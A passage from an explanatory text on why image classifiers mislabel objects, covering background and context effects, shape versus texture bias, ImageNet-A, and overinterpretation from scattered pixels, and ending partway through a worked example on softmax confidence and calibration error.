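3. A program pasted up to four objects from each class onto each of 260 backgrounds, at random positions. No object was more than half as wide or half as high as the background. This produced 953,862 pictures.

Each background keeps the class of the photograph it came from, such as "television" for a living room whose television has been removed. The mismatch is then the distance between that class and the class of the pasted object. Bersch and colleagues calculate it from the weights in a classifier's last layer. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists of weights for two labels, the distance is

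Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (|wᵢ| |wⱼ|)

Here wᵢ · wⱼ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |wᵢ| is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. The distance is 0 if the same features count for and against both labels in the same proportions.

Suppose a classifier has only three features, for yellow, petals and wheels. Its weights are (2, 2, 0) for "sunflower", (1, 2, 0) for "daisy" and (2, 0, 2) for "school bus". The cosine distance from sunflower to daisy is 1 − 6/6.32, or about 0.05. The distance from sunflower to school bus is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5, because yellow is the only feature they share.

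Real classifiers have hundreds or thousands of features, and their weights differ from one classifier to another. Bersch and colleagues therefore calculated the distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure, the nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "coral reef" are sea creatures. The researchers then ranked the classes of the pasted objects from nearest to furthest for each background.

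### A steady fall in accuracy

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures to phrases. Every model's accuracy fell steadily with distance, with no sudden drop at any point. Top-1 accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower at the 25 furthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, depending on the model, and the average difference was 14.5 points. The odds of a correct label fell by about 4 per cent for every 100 places in the ranking.

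The drop is similar in size to the one in ImageNet-9, but the two aren't directly comparable. ImageNet-9 compares backgrounds from the same class with random ones, among nine broad classes, while ImageNet-OOC1k compares backgrounds from related classes with those from very unrelated ones, among 1,000 classes.

Bersch and colleagues also removed the scenery altogether, placing the objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, and the choice among the three backgrounds made little difference. The models still recognised most of the objects they had recognised before, so they relied mainly on the object, with some help from the scenery.

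When shown backgrounds with no object in them, six representative models gave the missing object's label in 13.3 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, nearly nine times as many as chance would produce. For example, a model might label the background of a bird photograph as a different kind of bird. Some of the other wrong answers were reasonable descriptions of the background, such as "seashore" for a coast.

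The image-filling program might have restored some trace of the object. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs for this reason, since a program might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The manual checks in ImageNet-OOC1k make obvious traces unlikely, but they cannot rule out traces that a person would miss.

The 13.3 per cent is the most relevant of these results to the pumpkin. It means that an empty field can sometimes be enough for a model to give a specific label, and that the label is likely to be something that belongs in a field. The fall with distance is less relevant because pumpkins and sunflowers are both plants and probably not far apart on this measure. That result also counts every wrong label equally, so it doesn't show in what share of errors the model named the background's class.

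### Natural scenes interfere more than rooms and streets

The steady fall in accuracy is an average over 260 backgrounds, and some of them don't show it. Bersch and colleagues used five models to correlate distance with accuracy for each background. The correlation was strongly negative for 129 backgrounds and weakly negative for 55. For the other 76 it was positive, meaning that objects were easier to recognise when they were less related to the scene.

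The backgrounds with strongly negative correlations were mostly natural scenes, such as fields, forests, snow and sea. Positive correlations were more common for human settings, such as rooms, roads and yards. This could be because almost anything can turn up on a table, while few things turn up in the open sea, so a natural scene provides more specific evidence. Bersch and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. They paired every background with the same classes of objects, so the difference cannot come from the choice of objects.

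### Did the pasting cause the errors?

A pasted object can have rough edges, the wrong lighting or an odd size. If these faults were worse for distant pairs, they could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the scene's meaning. This is unlikely, because the program chose positions and sizes without regard to distance. Bersch and colleagues still measured 18 properties of the pasted pictures, including the object's size, how far it was from the edge and the complexity of its outline. None varied much with distance. The area of the rectangle around the object contributed the most, but it accounted for less than 0.4 points of the 14.5-point fall in accuracy.

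Some objects are also harder to recognise than others on any background, and they would exaggerate the effect if they happened to be far from most of the backgrounds. After Bersch and colleagues allowed for the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, as well as for size and position, the fall shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the original fall therefore seems to come from which objects were at which distance. The remaining fall appeared in all 35 models. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, allowing for sharp changes of brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no further difference.

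These checks treat the object and the background separately, so they cannot detect a fault that arises only in particular combinations of the two, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right. If unrelated pairs tend to have more such mismatches, the mismatches may account for part of the 9.9 points.

Real photographs of objects in unusual places avoid the problem. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) collected about 21,000 photographs in ten classes, using searches such as "bird indoors", and had people record the location, weather and time of day. They tested eight ImageNet classifiers and similar models. Accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points lower in uncommon locations than in common ones. When they also counted unusual weather and night-time as uncommon, the gap was 21.6 points for CLIP and 29.8 for a ResNet.

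A ResNet-50 labelled a cat in water "brown bear". A saliency map highlighted the wet brown fur but little of the cat's head, so the water may not have been the only cause.

The accuracy gaps on these photographs are larger than on ImageNet-OOC1k, but other difficulties probably account for part of them. Fog and snow can hide an object, and a plane on water is likely to be a seaplane, which looks different from the airliners and warplanes in ImageNet. Pasting the same object onto different backgrounds avoids these problems, but the images may look unnatural. Accuracy falls in both kinds of test, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect either to unnatural images or to other differences between real photographs.

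### Is the measure of distance circular?

The distances in ImageNet-OOC1k come from ten classifiers, eight of which were also among the 35 models tested. Those eight might therefore do badly at large distances only because their own weights had helped define the distances. Bersch and colleagues found that contributing to the measure made little difference. The average fall was 15.4 points for the eight models that had contributed, 17.2 for six close relatives that had not, and 13.3 for the 21 models from unrelated families.

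They also built new measures from three networks trained on unlabelled pictures. They kept the networks fixed, trained a new last layer on each with ImageNet's labels, and used the new weights to calculate distances. The combined result was a fall of 12.0 points, close to the original 14.5.

Other ways of measuring similarity gave different results. When Bersch and colleagues compared example pictures from each class directly, accuracy fell at first and then rose, ending about 2 points higher than it began. In most models, accuracy also did not fall steadily when they measured similarity by the distance between class names, calculated from CLIP's text features, or by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories.

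In the experiment, accuracy is lower when the background comes from a class that classifiers separate more sharply from the object's class. Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall as a scene looks stranger to people, and nobody has compared this separation between classes with human judgements.

Some of the fall also follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. A background from a daisy photograph tends to activate features that have positive weights for "daisy". If the weights for "sunflower" are similar, which is what a small distance means, the same features also raise the "sunflower" logit, and the background supports a pasted sunflower almost as well as a daisy. Any measure based on classifier weights will have this connection, including the ones from the three extra networks. The controls show that the result isn't peculiar to particular models, but they don't make the distance independent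 of how classifiers work. The experiment still measures the size of the effect, which the arithmetic alone does not determine.

### Objects that the patches identify and the final answer misses

A classifier could fail on an unfamiliar background because its features for the object are too weak, or because something else outweighs them. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. The model keeps a list of numbers for each patch and one additional list, the class token, which collects information from all the patches. The last layer normally uses only the class token. The researchers also applied this layer to each patch's list to see which label that patch would have produced, a technique known as the logit lens.

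An error is "found-but-lost" when at least 20 patches produce the right label but the final answer is wrong. In a sample of 75,000 pasted pictures, the model labelled 57.2 per cent correctly. Another 14.1 per cent were found-but-lost, about a third of all errors. In the remaining errors, fewer than 20 patches produced the right label.

The right label usually ranked second in the found-but-lost cases and was among the top five in 98.7 per cent of them. In the other errors it typically ranked ninth. By the last layer, an average of 142 patches had the right label in the clearest correct cases, compared with 54 in the found-but-lost cases and between 3 and 4 in the other errors.

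The objects cover only about a tenth of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches, but a patch that contains none of the object can still produce the right label because information spreads between patches at every layer. In the found-but-lost cases, this spread stops early. The labels of the class token and the patches get closer to the right class until the second-last layer. In the last layer, the patches continue in that direction, but the class token turns back towards other classes.

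This resembles the earlier result from retraining the last layer on Waterbirds, where networks had adequate features for the birds but gave them too little weight. The evidence here is weaker because Bersch and colleagues observed what happened inside the model but did not establish why the class token changed. Found-but-lost errors also increased only modestly with distance, and most of the fall in accuracy came from pictures where few patches had identified the object.

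To test whether the lost answers were recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule for swapping the first and second labels. The swap takes place if three conditions hold:

- The patches that support the second label are closer together than those that support the first, as they would be if they marked a single object.
- The two logits differ by less than 1.
- The two labels are far enough apart in the distance measure, so that the rule doesn't keep exchanging one breed of dog for another.

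The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. Bersch and colleagues had chosen the thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures, so this figure is too optimistic as a forecast. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. One of these averages its patches instead of using a class token, and 14.9 per cent of its answers were still found-but-lost, so the problem isn't limited to models with a class token. Nobody has done the equivalent test on convolutional networks.

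### Patches of soil and leaves

Field photographs pose a particular difficulty because a plant and its surroundings can look much alike. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (September 2026), Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues tested how much a network can tell from a small piece of such a picture. They used eight public collections, seven from agriculture and one of flowers, and trained four convolutional networks on whole pictures from each. From every test picture, they cut five squares of 20 by 20 pixels, one at each corner and one in the centre. They enlarged the squares to the usual input size and ran the networks on them without further training.

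The table gives the average accuracy over the four networks. The patch figures are also averaged over the five positions. "Chance" is one divided by the number of labels. The last column is for a second test, in which every class had the same number of pictures. The researchers ran this test only on the four collections with the highest patch scores relative to chance.

| Collection | Labels | Chance | Whole pictures | Patches | Patches with balanced classes |
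|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop (crops and weeds) | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | two networks above chance, two at chance |
| DeepWeeds (weed species) | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | near chance |
| OpenSprayer (weeds from the air) | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | all four above chance |
| Cassava (diseases) | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | mixed, clearest for one network |
| Sugarcane (diseases) | 11 | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | not tested |
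| PlantVillage (diseases) | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | not tested |
| Oxford 102 (flowers) | 102 | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% | not tested |
| PlantDoc (diseases) | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | not tested |

Unequal class sizes explain much of the WeedCrop result, in which a tiny square seems to be almost as good as the whole picture. If 90 per cent of the pictures in a collection show crops, a network that labels every picture "crop" is right 90 per cent of the time without using the picture. The table's definition of chance does not allow for this.

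With balanced classes, two of the WeedCrop networks scored almost exactly 50 per cent. Their average precision, the share of times a label was correct when used, was about 25 per cent. A network that gives every picture the same label gets these figures, because its precision is 50 per cent for the label it uses and zero for the other. The DeepWeeds networks also appear to have given most patches one or a few common labels. The best evidence that the patches contain real information comes from OpenSprayer, where all four networks stayed clearly above chance after balancing.

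Even there, the information may not come from the background. Dalal and colleagues note that a patch can include part of the plant, especially when the plant fills most of the frame, so the corner of a weed photograph may well show weed. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a network that can't label an enlarged square of 20 pixels may still rely on the wider scene in a full picture. The result for Oxford 102 therefore doesn't prove that flower classifiers don't use the surrounding field.

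The background of an outdoor photograph does not always help predict the label. Predictions from patches of PlantDoc's field photographs were no more accurate than guessing, while predictions from patches of PlantVillage's images, which show leaves on plain backgrounds under controlled conditions, were somewhat more accurate. The background probably helps when soil, light or camera position differs from one label to another, as the bubbles did in Dietterich's insect photographs. The risk for a sunflower classifier would depend on how people had collected the pictures of each plant.

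### Recognising the object and its setting separately

Removing the background would prevent many of these errors but also remove real evidence. Many mushroom species, for example, grow only in certain surroundings. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) trained a network on photographs of fungi cropped to the specimen. Its accuracy was 45.0 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for a network trained and tested on whole pictures. Some of that loss may come from inaccurate cropping, but the researchers argue that it is wrong to treat all context as spurious.

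Their method, published in October 2025, labels both possible objects and the whole picture, then chooses between the results. A separate program first draws boxes around possible objects without naming them, and gives each box a score, w, for how likely it is to contain a complete object. The classifier then labels the contents of each box with confidence p, and the method selects the box with the highest w × p. The classifier also labels the whole picture, and the method multiplies that confidence by the highest w of any box. The final label is the one with the larger product.

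The table gives the top-1 accuracy of one convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which the researchers used without retraining. "Centre crop" is a simpler alternative that only cuts off the edges of the picture.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Centre crop | Object box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet classes with very typical backgrounds | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
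| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Objects in unusual positions and places (ObjectNet) | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them (ImageNet-A) | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

Using the object box alone works best on the two hardest collections, but it loses about 5 points where the background is typical of the object. Combining the two answers recovers that loss and keeps most of the gains. The researchers acknowledge that part of the small improvement on ordinary ImageNet pictures may come only from having two predictions instead of one.

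The centre crop helps nearly as much as the full method on the rare backgrounds and on ObjectNet, so much of the gain there may come from making the object larger in the frame rather than from locating it. On ImageNet-A the centre crop helps only a little, so locating the object matters more there.

The method often fails because it doesn't locate the object correctly. When Janouskova and colleagues gave the correct label to the program that draws the boxes, the combined method did better than classifying the whole picture on typical backgrounds too. In real use the correct label is unknown, and a box may contain the wrong object or cut off part of the right one.

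The method can mislabel the pumpkin even with a perfect box around it. If that box has the highest w in the picture, both products contain the same w, so the method returns the label with the higher confidence. The whole picture gives "sunflower" with 91 per cent confidence, so the combined answer is still "sunflower" if the classifier labels the boxed pumpkin correctly with 85 per cent.

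## Colour, texture and small fragments as misleading cues

Cropping the photo tightly around the pumpkin removes the field but keeps the orange skin and ribs, so the classifier may mislabel the pumpkin even on a bare table. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much networks depend on an object's surface, partly because different tests give different results.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

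In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how networks label an object that has the shape of one category and the surface of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the fine patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures. This produced 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

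The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly, so an unfamiliar cat or elephant could not explain the results. They converted each network's ImageNet label into one of 16 broad categories, including cat, elephant, clock and bottle. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on an icon for one of the same categories.

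The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for three older convolutional networks. ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 64 per cent confidence.

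Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. The surface no longer helped to predict the label, and the network's shape preference rose to 81 per cent. Since the network's design was the same, the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. The new network's top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for the original. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on the ordinary ones alone, raised accuracy to 76.7 per cent.

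This design can show which cue determines the label when two cues conflict, but not how much the network depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph of a pumpkin, where the shape and skin texture agree.

### Objections to the mixed images

The 2018 result became a standard way of describing the difference between networks and people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the procedure:

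- The "texture" often includes colour and recognisable bits of shape, so an answer that follows it may not be due to texture.
- Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, so there is much more of the texture than of the object.
- People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

Two other papers support the second objection. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes an experiment that kept the texture inside the object's outline but gradually faded it from the background. As the background faded, shape preference rose steadily in every model, reaching 70 to 80 per cent on a white background in vision transformers, including CLIP. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background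 texture from the test pictures raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training them on stylised pictures did.

Many of the mixed images are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of these images. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

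Kim and colleagues also object to the score itself. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same shape-preference score as one that names the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent. This matters because convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually name neither in the mixed images when they can use all their labels. On average, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent.

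### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when one cue becomes harder to use, which is a simpler test than putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the object's overall shape. Using a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts the shape of its parts, which they call local shape. A smoothing filter that keeps strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to grey removes colour.

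Twenty people labelled the pictures after seeing each for 200 milliseconds, this time choosing from a list of written names. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
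| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but nearly three-quarters when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Modern training, with more varied pictures and a longer schedule, cut the loss from the finer shuffle by nearly half, so the network's design doesn't fix its dependence on local shape either.

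Comparisons between the columns are less secure than those between the rows, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements on ImageNet pictures, a smoothing filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape, so a bigger loss from shuffling is not surprising. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. The people and networks in the table were tested on the same alterations, so it is safer to conclude that each of them disturbed the basic ResNet-50 more than it disturbed people.

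Some of the dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they count many bottles side by side as a texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A pumpkin's ribs could be either, since they are a repeated pattern of contours. Both groups' results are compatible with a network that relies on both kinds of small-scale structure and uses the arrangement of parts less than people do.

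Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on several other photograph collections, including the Oxford 102 flower collection, and found that removing colour reduced performance only slightly. Performance fell more on most of their medical collections and on satellite and aerial pictures, where colour is closely related to the diagnosis or the type of land. These results are averages over whole collections, so a network that can identify most flowers by shape and texture without colour can still mislabel a few objects because of a misleading colour.

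### Shape and texture in newer models

Kim and colleagues took a third approach and tested each cue separately. They chose ten groups of ImageNet classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. From 300 photographs in each group, they made pictures that contain only the shape or only the texture. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all the model's labels, so second place earns 1/2 and hundredth place earns 1/100. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores.

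By this measure ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the new figure depends partly on how easy the chosen classes are, because the shape and texture pictures come from different classes. And since no picture contains both cues, the test can show that a network recognises each of them but not which one it would use if they conflicted.

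Larger models, and those trained with language, lean more towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found a shape preference of about 60 per cent for a large version of CLIP on the original cue-conflict images. Models that answered written questions about the images ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent, still well below the figure for people. Changing the wording of the question moved one such model's shape preference between 49 and 72 per cent, so the figure isn't a fixed property of how the model processes the picture.

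Training on language may be one cause of a preference for shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a clear shift towards shape when language guides a network's training on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But language can't be the only cause, because Kim and colleagues also found this preference in DINOv2, a family of large models trained on pictures without text.

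The 2018 figure of 22 per cent describes one older network on one unusual set of images, so it is poor evidence that a current classifier would ignore a pumpkin's shape. But none of the later work shows that surface cues have stopped mattering, and a classifier that relies more on shape on average can still mislabel individual images because of colour or texture.

### Photographs chosen to defeat a network

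Unedited photographs provide many such errors. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are easy for people but that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Unlike their collection of objects missing from the ImageNet list, it contains only objects that are on the list. They assembled it in four steps:

1. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from sites where users label or tag their own photographs. They chose classes that are hard to confuse innocently, so two similar breeds of terrier would not count as a serious mistake.
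2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They discarded the picture if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either network gave the right label more than 15 per cent confidence.
3. They limited each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx", to 15 pictures.
4. Graduate students picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

The filtered set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 pictures. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.2 per cent of them correctly, and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used in the filtering, also scored about 2 per cent. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90 per cent on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students would label about 90 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly.

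In one example, a network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94 per cent confidence. This may be because people often photograph jack-o'-lanterns in the dark with a candle glowing inside. A small orange light against black would then be good evidence for "jack-o'-lantern" in the training pictures, and the network could use that cue even when there is no pumpkin in the image.

A network labelled a dragonfly near a yellow shovel "banana", apparently because of the colour. Hendrycks and colleagues tested colour directly on one photograph that the network had labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed its colours, the network labelled it correctly. This shows that colour can decide the label when the shapes stay the same, though a single photograph can't show how common such errors are.

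Texture seems to explain few of the failures in ImageNet-A. Training on pictures with the surface style of paintings had raised ResNet-50's shape preference to 81 per cent, but it raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. This is not conclusive, because the filter had removed every picture on which ResNet-50 came close to the right answer, so a moderate improvement might not change many labels.

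The filter also makes the collection useless for estimating how often a classifier is wrong in ordinary use. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, and only 8,925, or 11 per cent, passed the second step. Limiting repeats of the same confusion left 1,452, from which the students selected 80. ResNet-50 had therefore done at least partly well on 89 per cent of the dragonflies, but the collection excludes those photographs. The score of about 2 per cent is the result of choosing photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong.

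Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because a network whose mistakes resemble ResNet-50's will score lower than an equally accurate network with different mistakes. The low score of DenseNet-121 shows that it shares weaknesses with ResNet-50.

Later models do much better, though the gains vary by model. A large version of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, scored 28.2 per cent on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model, trained on images with text, that averages 86.6 per cent over a set of ImageNet robustness tests without training on ImageNet's labels. Its score on ImageNet-A alone could be higher or lower than that average. The small ConvNeXt in the October 2025 work on object boxes scored only 10.4 per cent on the whole pictures.

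### When a twentieth of the picture is enough

Some misleading cues, such as a yellow shovel, are things a person can recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks can also label images confidently from scattered pixels that mean nothing to people.

They worked first with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Their procedure hides pixels one at a time by replacing them with the average colour of the collection. At each step, the computer tests every remaining pixel and hides the one whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The pixels that last longest best support the label. A "sufficient subset" is a minimal group of pixels that keeps the confidence above a chosen threshold when all the others are hidden.

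With a threshold of 99 per cent, the average subset contained less than 5 per cent of the picture, about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5 per cent of every picture and measured how well networks could label what was left. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet18.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
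| Whole | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The network was also slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the whole pictures. Four people who tried to label pictures from the selected pixels alone were right 19.2 per cent of the time, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

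The second row is less surprising than it looks, because the procedure selects pixels that preserve the network's original answer. The result does not show whether those pixels are useful evidence or a peculiarity of that network. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks on only the selected pixels of the training pictures (fourth row). These networks labelled the selected pixels of new pictures almost as well as ordinary networks label whole ones. If the patterns had been accidents of the training pictures, learning them would not have helped with new pictures. The result also held when one network design selected the pixels and another learned from them. The patterns are therefore regularities of the collection, like the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

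This argument has a weakness. The first network used the whole of each test picture to select the pixels that best supported its own label. The selection may therefore carry information about that label, which the new network could learn to use. If so, the 95 per cent exaggerates how much the pixels would reveal on their own. The random pixels in the last row avoid this problem because no network chose them, and they still gave an accuracy of 51.3 per cent, five times what guessing would achieve. So a small scatter of pixels does contain information about the label, though probably not as much as the fourth row suggests.

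Carter and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet, using a faster version of the procedure that hides many pixels at once. For Inception v3, a convolutional network, an average of 9 per cent of a picture was enough for 90 per cent confidence. These pixels were concentrated along the borders, away from the object in most photographs. For a pizza they were mainly the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign they were sky. New networks trained on a selected 10 per cent of each picture reached 71.4 per cent top-1 accuracy, compared with about 77 per cent for the original network on whole pictures.

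Bamboo and sky are background cues that can also help predict the label in new ImageNet photographs, because people photograph pandas in bamboo and traffic lights from below. These cues may not help with pictures from another source.

The fact that the pixels cluster at the borders is weaker evidence about what the network normally uses. Carter and colleagues also got subsets with many border pixels when they applied the faster procedure to CIFAR-10, but the slower procedure had produced different subsets for the same task. A picture can contain several groups of pixels that are each sufficient for the label. If one such group is in the sky, the network can label the picture from the sky alone, but it may still rely mainly on the traffic light when the light is visible.

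On CIFAR-10, the subsets of pixels sufficient for wrong labels were consistently smaller than those for right ones. The network's lower confidence on wrong labels can't explain the difference, because lower confidence would normally mean that it needed more pixels to reach the threshold. A few patches of orange or a strip of field may likewise be enough to get the pumpkin labelled "sunflower".

Carter and colleagues found two ways to make networks depend on more of the picture. Averaging the logits of several separately trained networks made the pixel subsets larger, probably because a few pixels that are enough for one network are rarely enough for the others. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing had a similar effect. For ResNet18, this lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent, but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on pictures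 with added blur, noise and other damage.

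## Why a wrong label can come with high confidence

In the experiments by Carter and colleagues, about 50 scattered pixels were often enough to keep a network's confidence at 99 per cent. This is possible because confidence depends on how far the highest logit is above the others, and its calculation doesn't include how often such a label is right.

### What the softmax measures

Suppose a classifier with three labels produces the logits below for the pumpkin photograph. The last two columns show the effect of dividing every logit by 2 before applying the softmax.

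| Label | Logit | Softmax | Logit ÷ 2 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunflower | 8 | 94.7% | 4 | 76.6% |
| pumpkin | 5 | 4.7% | 2.5 | 17.1% |
| hay | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 6.3% |

The gap of 3 between the two highest logits gives odds of e³, or about 20:1, for sunflower against pumpkin. Anything that widens the gap raises the confidence, including two overlapping cues that the classifier counts separately.

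Temperature scaling divides the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 94.7 to 76.6 per cent. The order of the logits stays the same at any temperature above zero, so the image is still wrongly labelled "sunflower".

A temperature below 1 raises the confidence. At 0.5, the logits double to 16, 10 and 6, and the confidence rises to 99.7 per cent. Training can also enlarge the logits by increasing the weights in the last layer. If the photograph really showed a sunflower, the cross-entropy loss would be 0.055 with the original logits and 0.0025 with the doubled ones. The label was already right, so accuracy does not change, but the loss falls by 95 per cent. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart after the network has labelled nearly every training picture correctly.

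For the pumpkin, the same doubling raises the loss from about 3 to 6, because it makes a wrong label more confident. Once the network labels almost all its training pictures correctly, few of them raise the loss in this way, but it still mislabels some new pictures. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test pictures got worse even as the share of wrong labels fell from 29 to 27 per cent. The network was learning to label more pictures correctly, but this made its probabilities less accurate.

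The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so values of −2, −5 and −7 give the same three percentages as 8, 5 and 3. A photograph of a tractor might have features that count against all three labels and still be labelled "sunflower" with 94.7 per cent confidence, because the list has no "none of these" option. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small artificial dataset in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A point far from every class can get high confidence if it lies well to one side of the boundary between two classes, while a member of a class gets low confidence if it lies near the boundary.

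### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 pictures labelled with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should have the correct label. A single photograph can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, so researchers sort many test pictures into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

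ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + (n₂/n) × |acc₂ − conf₂| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here n is the number of pictures, M the number of bins, and n₁ the number of pictures in the first bin. The share of correct labels in that bin is acc₁, and its average confidence is conf₁. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented test pictures, all with confidence of at least 50 per cent.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct labels | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
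|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 112 (56%) | 4 points | 0.8 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 234 (78%) | 2 points | 0.6 points |
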